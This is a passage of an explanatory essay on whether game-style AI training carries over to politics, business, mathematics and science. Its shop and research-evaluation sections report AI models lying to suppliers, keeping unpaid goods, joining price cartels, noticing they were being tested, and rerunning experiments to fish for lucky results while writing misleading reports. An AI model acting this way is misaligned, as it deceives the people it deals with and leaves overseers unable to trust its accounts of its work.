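| 1 | Roads | Schools | Tax cut |
| 2 | Schools | Tax cut | Roads |
| 3 | Tax cut | Roads | Schools |

Two-thirds of voters may prefer roads to schools, two-thirds schools to a tax cut, and two-thirds a tax cut to roads. A program rewarded whenever a majority preferred its new plan to the old one could then win every vote while cycling through the same three plans, as self-play can cycle through the three moves in rock-paper-scissors.

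Awarding points avoids the circle but creates another problem. Suppose five voters each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three rank roads first, schools second and the tax cut last. The other two rank schools first, the tax cut second and roads last. Schools win with 7 points, against 6 for roads and 2 for the tax cut. If the council then drops the tax cut from the ballot, roads beat schools by three votes to two, although no voter has changed how they rank the two.

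In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such defect when there are three or more options. He wanted a method that would:

- produce a consistent ranking for the group, whatever the voters' own rankings
- put one option above another whenever every voter does
- rank any two options using only how voters rank those two
- give no single voter the power to decide every result

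No method can do all four. In the examples, majority voting fails the first condition and points fail the third.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't rule out scores based on how strongly people feel. But somebody would have to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and voters would have reason to exaggerate. Majority votes also don't always produce circles. If the options run from low to high spending and each voter prefers options closer to a favourite amount, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. Elections can therefore work well enough in practice, but the voters' rankings don't give a program a reward to maximise on everyone's behalf.

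Profit gives a firm a far more usable score than anything a town has, because the firm's owners mostly want money, and money can be added up. However, profit leaves out harm to suppliers, customers and neighbours unless that harm costs the firm money, either through the law or through lost sales.

Researchers can choose a score for a simulated society and train a program to raise it. In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce built the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which a few agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for money. Another program set their income tax, and both the agents and this program learned by reinforcement learning. The agents reacted much as Lucas would have expected, with some learning to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax. The program's tax still beat an economists' formula by 16% on the researchers' score, which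 multiplied equality by total output.

When people played a version of the game for real money, the learned tax did only about as well as the formula. The score also reflects an ethical judgement about how to trade output against equality, which a voter could reject while fully understanding the simulation. For example, an economy with an output of 1,000 and equality of 0.5 gets the same score as one with an output of 625 and equality of 0.8.

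### Learning with copies and playing with strangers

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy gives a player in two-player poker disappears when players' interests partly align. There are often several equilibria, as with the lemonade sellers, and a program can't learn which one a stranger will choose by practising with a copy of itself.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues gave a simple example in 2020. Two partners each choose one of ten levers, and they earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay $1 each and the tenth pays 90 cents. In self-play, both copies of a program settle on the same $1 lever, but a separately trained program may settle on a different one. If two strangers each choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and earn an average of 11 cents. They would do much better with the 90-cent lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play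 doesn't lead to this choice, because two copies earn more by agreeing on a $1 lever.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, the cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. Programs trained by self-play develop private codes. For example, a hint about red cards might mean that the partner should discard their oldest card. Hu and colleagues found that one leading method averaged about 24 out of 25 points when its programs played with themselves, but only about 2.5 when they played with programs from separate training runs.

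The researchers then shuffled the colours differently for each partner during training, so that codes based on particular colours no longer worked. The resulting program averaged 15.75 points with human partners, compared with 9.15 for the ordinary self-play program. This simple change greatly improved the score, but it was still well below the score with copies.

Human ideas of fairness cause a different problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. If the second player is known to refuse anything below $4, the first does best to offer $4. The same reasoning works for any other minimum, so there are many equilibria. Copies of an AI trained only to earn money may well end up making tiny offers, because the second player gains something by accepting even $1.

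In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the offer is refused. People typically offer 40% to 50%, and they often refuse offers below 20%. Suppose the sum is $10, and people accept $1 one time in five and $4 nineteen times in twenty. Offering $1 works well for a program playing against itself, but with people it earns an average of $1.80, while offering $4 earns $5.70.

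Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe in which seven players make and break alliances, was a harder test. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin, Noam Brown and colleagues trained a program by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game its play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. The following year, Meta's Cicero combined planning with a model of how people play and a language model for negotiation. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Cicero learned conventions from human data that it could not have learned from self-play. Language models have learned many such conventions from text, so they start with an advantage over AlphaZero's method in this kind of setting.

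### AI-run shops and businesses

Businesses run by AI provide more direct evidence. *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave when they work on their own. A model receives $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, trusted ones go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The instructions state that the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

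In a competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports their profits and the behaviour that produced them.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
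| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Claude Opus 5.5 once lied to a new supplier, saying its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. The scoring has no penalty for this. But the most profitable model didn't lie, so a high score didn't require dishonesty. The models also had trouble keeping agreements with each other. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

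These balances are up to 31 times the starting money, so the models run the shop competently. However, they earn less than half of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could earn in a year.

A simulation also has designers, and a model may start thinking about them instead of its customers. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November at running a simulated vending machine business. It recognised the test and remembered details of how the simulated customers respond to prices. It suspected, largely correctly, that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. But it placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices.

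Customers in a real shop may behave in ways its designers did not anticipate. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the first phase lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a steep loss. For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools, such as software for keeping track of customers, and opened vending machines in New York and London. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared in this phase.

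Law and manipulation were still problems. When an employee suggested fixing the price of a large onion delivery in advance, the AI was ready to agree until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Its customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick it, so the shop was harder to run than an ordinary one in some ways and more forgiving in others.

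Choosing a business is harder than running one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to come up with their own businesses and sell to the public. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. One business, which sold funeral programmes with same-day delivery, made two sales and lost $503.

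GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so a model that spent nothing would have beaten it. Profit is therefore a poor score over a few days, when a cautious business and a hopeless one look the same. The experiment is also weak evidence that people would do better, because most human start-ups would lose money in their first 77 hours too, and Andon Labs had no human comparison group.

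### AI forecasts of political events

Elections and wars involve all three difficulties, yet AI forecasters now predict them about as well as the best people do. In the seasonal Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast about fifty events, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September that a bot had won, the first AI to do so.

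A single cup involves a lot of luck, so team comparisons are more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

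Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that they worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. Its other argument, that Metaculus's professionals lead AI systems by a large margin, no longer holds.

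Some of the AI systems' success may come from copying market prices. On part of ForecastBench, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the event. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price. This part of the test therefore provides little evidence about the independent judgement of either the AI systems or the human forecasters.

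The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already nearly as accurate as chance allows. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster who says 70% still has an average squared error of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has an error of 0.22. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction has held so far, as AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters but not clearly passed them. If their scores keep improving at the recent rate, AI systems should clearly pass the best people within a year or two.

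Forecasting tournaments are also more like games than government is. The questions are precise, an organiser decides who was right, and the forecasts usually have little effect on the events. A government needs to know what would happen if it changed a policy, which is the kind of question Lucas warned about. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

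Confounding can also mislead anyone who reads a conditional forecast as a causal one. For example, a forecast may link a party's victory to a weak economy because a failing economy helps that party win. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game and change a single decision.

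### Whether a relative advantage is enough

Optimists reply that people face these obstacles too. No politician has a simulator of the country, and no chief executive can practise a merger a million times. To be superhuman, an AI therefore only has to cope with change and uncertainty better than people do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) makes this case for forecasting. De Neufville doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best forecasters, and now works with an AI forecasting company. He admits that AI systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections, but says people have the same faults. He thinks AI's main advantage is speed, because in half an hour a system can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

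The reply is right that a trader needs only to be better than other traders, and a shop needs only to attract customers from the shop next door. But other people react to that advantage. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

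Outperforming people is less useful to an AI where people have to agree on the goal. An AI might predict how roads and schools would affect traffic and exam results better than any official, but the town's three groups of voters could accept every forecast and still rank the options differently.

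## Mathematics and science that can be made game-like

Mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct, though they argue about which theorems are worth proving. Chemists and biologists can settle many disputes by measurement. Some scientific work therefore has game-like features that politics lacks, though how many it has varies widely.

| Work | Simulator | Practice | Score |
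|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Perfect: the proof checker | Unlimited | Exact: a proof passes or fails |
| Predicting protein structures | Approximate and slow | Decades of measured structures instead | Clear: distance from the measured structure |
| Discovering materials | Approximate calculations | Fast on a computer, slow in a laboratory | Disputed: measurements need interpretation |
| AI research with a set measure | Not needed: experiments run on computers | Minutes to days per experiment | Clear |
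| Open-ended AI research | Not needed | Minutes to days per experiment | Experts' opinions |

### Proving a theorem in Lean

A formal proof uses a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Lean, the best-known program of this kind, turns a theorem into something like a one-player game. The position is the *proof state*, which lists the known facts and what is left to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes the proof state. The player wins when nothing is left to prove.

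One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself.

| Move | Known afterwards | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | a is even, b is even | a + b is even |
| Unpack "a is even" | a = m + m, b is even | a + b is even |
| Unpack "b is even" | a = m + m, b = n + n | a + b is even |
| Offer m + n as half of a + b | The same | a + b = (m + n) + (m + n) |
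| Call the arithmetic solver | The same | Nothing |

Suppose the player offers *m* instead of *m + n*. Lean allows the move, and the player now has to prove that a + b = m + m, which is false unless b is zero. The player can go on trying moves forever in this hopeless position, whereas a blunder in Go eventually loses the game. Lean returns an error if a move makes no sense, such as unpacking a fact that isn't there. But formal proof lacks the limited list of legal moves that board games have, because the player could have offered any expression as half of a + b.

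It also lacks an opponent who gets stronger as the player does, so somebody has to supply problems of suitable difficulty.

### How AlphaProof trained

DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to play this game by reinforcement learning. Few theorems existed in Lean compared with the millions of positions in Go records, so DeepMind first had to make more. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, a version of the language model Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions. This produced about 80 million training problems, many of them different translations of the same problem.

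Some of the translations were wrong, but that did little harm. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and a disproof of a mistranslated problem is still correct mathematics that it can learn from.

The training loop resembles AlphaZero's. A network suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Some moves split a goal in two. For example, to prove that a number is divisible by 6, a player can show that it is divisible by 2 and by 3. The player must prove both parts, so the search rates the position by the harder one. When Lean confirms a proof, the network trains on it, which helps it solve harder problems.

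For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the test. It generated many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and practised on them until it could solve the original. The variants served partly the same purpose as an equal opponent in self-play, because a few of them were usually at about the right difficulty.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

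Other programs soon overtook it. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two systems each wrote Lean proofs for all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition. Two systems have also produced formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer.

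On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that a smooth fluid flow can break down. The proof covers fluids pushed by a smooth outside force, which the prize problem allows. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, one agent would have needed about a hundred years to do the same amount of work.

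OpenAI published the proof both in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean. Mathematicians can trust the Lean version's conclusion without following every step, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the question, which can be fiddly. For example, Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation of a theorem about subtraction can produce a different theorem.

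Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy". In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the mathematical insight can be credited to the agents. Lean can't settle who thought of the approach, because it only checks whether the proof is correct.

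### Who made mathematics playable

Rao (2026), in *The Curiously Playable Universe*, argues that successes like AlphaProof's owe much to the people who turned mathematics into a good game. For centuries mathematicians relied on diagrams, physical analogies and intuition. In the twentieth century they rebuilt their subject around exact definitions and general structures, and later they wrote much of it into Lean's library.

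A group, for instance, is a set of objects with an operation for combining them, and a subgroup is a smaller group inside it. If x and y belong to a subgroup, then so does their product. In Lean, a player can prove this in one move because the library's definition of a subgroup already includes it. A proof from the basic rules of logic would be much longer, and a search for it would have far more ways to go wrong.

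This is a good explanation of why mathematics was ready for AI before most of science was. AI systems now do some of the groundwork too, as Gemini did when it translated those million problems. But translating a problem into existing concepts is different from inventing the concepts. People calculated the odds of dice games for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability its modern foundations in 1933, and his definitions were valuable because they united many separate problems in one theory.

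Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it doesn't measure whether the question was worth asking. Somebody could prove hundreds of theorems about primes whose digits add up to 7, and every proof would count as a win. In the case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute had chosen the question a quarter of a century before OpenAI's agents started work on it. A program could still learn to choose questions, perhaps from which theorems mathematicians go on to use, but its score would then be a proxy for value, and the program might raise it without choosing better questions.

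### AlphaFold and the protein data

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain, and researchers can score its predictions clearly. In a contest held every two years, the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimentalists have measured but not yet published, then compare each prediction with the measurement. The main score is the average of the percentages of the chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is about the width of an atom). If those percentages are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is about 84. In 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, far ahead of any other entrant.

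Predicting protein structure fits the three criteria in Hassabis's Nobel lecture. A protein has far too many possible shapes to try them all, the objective is clear, and there were plenty of measured structures to train on. AlphaFold also used records of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so the records contain clues to the shape.

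However, AlphaFold learned by comparing its predictions with known answers. This is closer to the first stage of AlphaGo, which imitated human moves, than to AlphaZero. AlphaFold had none of the elements that had worked in games, such as an opponent, a reward for winning or tree search. The closest it came to self-play was training on its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 proteins whose structures nobody had measured.

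AlphaFold is therefore evidence that a problem with a clear objective and plenty of data suits AI, but not that self-play or search transfers from Go to biology. AlphaProof is much better evidence that these methods transfer beyond Go. AlphaFold is also a weak test of Hassabis's criteria, because he presented them after it had succeeded. He and Silver had picked out protein folding in 2017, which strengthens the test somewhat, but researchers would learn more from applying the criteria to problems that AI hasn't solved yet.

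### The dispute over new materials

Materials science looks similar to protein folding at first. The number of possible crystals is vast, and physicists can use quantum mechanics to approximate the energy of each one. A crystal counts as stable if rearranging its atoms into other known materials wouldn't lower their energy.

In November 2023 DeepMind presented GNoME, a program that learned to predict these energies. In each round, a network picked out promising crystals, a slower quantum calculation checked them, and the network trained on the results. The share of its picks that passed the check rose from less than 10% to more than 80%. DeepMind published about 380,000 crystals that it considered the most stable, and noted that other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

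The loop is much like AlphaZero's, except that the score is a calculated energy, which doesn't measure whether anyone can make the crystal or whether it is useful. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed some of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements.

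Making the crystals is a more direct check, but it can also go wrong, as shown by the dispute over the 41 materials that Berkeley's A-Lab claimed to have made. The lab's robots tried to make 58 target materials, and its software analysed the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

The chemists who rejected the A-Lab's claims were led by Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave. They argued that in about two-thirds of the cases the product was probably a known material with two kinds of atom mixed at random. The predicted material had the same atoms in a regular order. The two materials can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software didn't allow for disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the measurements better, but said the aim had been to show what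 an autonomous laboratory could do.

The critics have the stronger case on whether the materials were new, which is the question that matters for a discovery program. A program trained on the A-Lab's results would learn to propose known materials, because it would be rewarded for each one. Better analysis can fix this mistake, but laboratories would still be slower than GNoME. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, attempting all 380,000 crystals would take about 300 years. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the most urgent question for policymakers and science funders.

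### Three tests of AI doing AI research

AI research needs no robots because its experiments run on computers. Three studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents could do this research themselves, and their results seem at first to conflict.

The most impressive result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which set eight research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model, each with an automatic score. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use one high-end chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert on each problem.

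Researchers compared how much computing time experts and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing time and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

The researchers classified 540 submissions by models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this may reflect the problems more than the models. People can apparently do well on these problems by tuning and combining known methods.

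Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the second study. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a new way of training language models. The goal was to match SDPO, a method developed by humans that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced it. Language models often learn from a single number per attempt, which makes it very hard to tell which parts of the attempt helped or hurt (the credit assignment problem). SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The model works out how it would have answered if it had seen the feedback, then trains to answer that way without it.

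Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look better. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Both models' write-ups of the results were misleading.

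The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still didn't match its results. So a shortage of ideas can't have been the only problem.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research tasks that had no automatic score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

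The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering. The agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, inconclusive tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

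### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is because some of the models were newer than others. Frontier models' multipliers on *TasteVal* have doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, Opus 4.8, the model that failed both of Kirgis and colleagues' tests, had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, fairly close to that of the best experts. It did well when it had a fixed problem and a quick score, and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

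Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score on four of their problems by hiding the scoring method and the data that the models had used to check their progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never worked without the score, so their performance might have fallen as much. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on how much a clear score matters in research, and the drops are in the direction one would expect from games.

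The studies also set very different standards. On *TasteVal*, a model had to beat an expert who had 40 hours of chip time. Epoch AI compared its models with a successful published method, which few human researchers would match on demand. The researchers who graded Opus 4.8's papers had spent months on the same questions. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, but the faults they describe, such as hand-picked data and sweeping conclusions from a few failed experiments, don't seem to come from prejudice. Two papers are a small sample, but repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar failures.

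### Automatic judges of research

If a program could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgments as a reward. Opus 4.8's reviews of its drafts never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. Kirgis and colleagues consider this promising but weak evidence, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The agents also made poor use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

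Direct tests of AI judges have been less encouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automatic judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than leading models, so developers can teach a program some of the scientists' taste. But the scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. An AI trained to get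 high ratings would probably propose safe ideas close to the scientists' existing work.

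## Language models trained on checkable tasks

Mathematics exam questions are far easier to mark than research ideas, and since 2024 developers have used them to train language models much as they once trained game programs. The model attempts a question several times, software checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method, usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, also works for programming problems, because software can run the model's code against a set of tests. Both kinds of problem are resettable, efficient and rewardable, which are Karpathy's three conditions for practice.

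In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported results for R1-Zero, a model that started from ordinary training on text and then learned only from automatic checks, with no worked solutions to imitate. This second stage raised its success rate on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 71%.

### Eight answers to one question

DeepSeek used a formula called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward *r*, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

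advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73. A wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
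|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of tokens in the other answers. A limit, typically 20%, keeps each update small. If a token starts an update with a probability of 10%, training stops raising it within that update once it reaches 12%.

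The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. All the rewards are 0, so the average is 0 and no answer is better than average. Even if one of the eight answers was only one mistake away from a correct solution, the formula scores it the same as gibberish. If the model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, only about 8% of its groups will contain a right answer, and if it has a 0.1% chance, fewer than 1% will.

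A group of eight right answers is as useless for training as a group of eight wrong ones. In 2025 Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance therefore had their training software discard both kinds and draw new questions until the batch was full. The model learns most from questions it gets right about half the time, for the same reason that equal opponents are best in self-play.

### Differences from self-play in Go

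| | AlphaZero | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random moves | Broad knowledge from text |
| Source of new challenges | An opponent that improves with it | Questions that developers supply |
| What it tries | One move at a time, after a search | Several complete answers |
| What it learns from | The search's probabilities for every move, plus the result | Usually one number for the whole answer |
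| Scorer | The rules | An answer key, software tests or a proof checker |

A language model has no opponent to make its problems harder as it improves. Once it can solve everything in its training set, the developers have to find or write more problems, as DeepMind did when it had a million translated for AlphaProof.

Credit assignment is also weaker. An answer may run to 10,000 tokens, and all of them get the same advantage. If the model follows a wrong approach for two pages, notices, and then solves the problem, training reinforces the wrong approach along with the solution, much as the original AlphaGo's self-play reinforced blunders in won games. The SDPO method uses written feedback, which can give a model more detailed guidance.

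Broad pretraining makes up for much of this. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME questions before reinforcement learning began. On questions of that difficulty, about three in four groups of sampled answers would contain at least one right answer. A program that began by typing random characters would almost never produce a right answer, so it would never start learning.

Researchers disagree over how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model could already do. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts per question and counted the questions they solved at least once. With enough attempts, models that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning solved as many questions as the trained ones, or more. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so on this evidence training mostly turns rare successes into reliable ones.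 That is still very useful, because few people want to search through hundreds of answers for a correct one. The finding may hold only for fairly short training runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* states that more reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking time.

### Whether the skill carries over

Most work can't be checked against an answer key. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same mathematics questions. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while the copy trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in them. So some of the benefit of reinforcement learning carries over, at least to other tests.

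Progress has been fastest where checking is easy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had recently sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before the new kind of training.

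The best-known measure of this progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when an AI completes it with a 50% success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

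*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, using a new task set that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

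The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

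METR also set two tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar. But METR's own label for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 is "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America also quotes the newer label. A design could meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to run. By METR's labels, models have improved at a task with no automatic check, though they aren't yet good at it.

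In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This resembles Claude Fable 5's weak results at judging AI safety proposals. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

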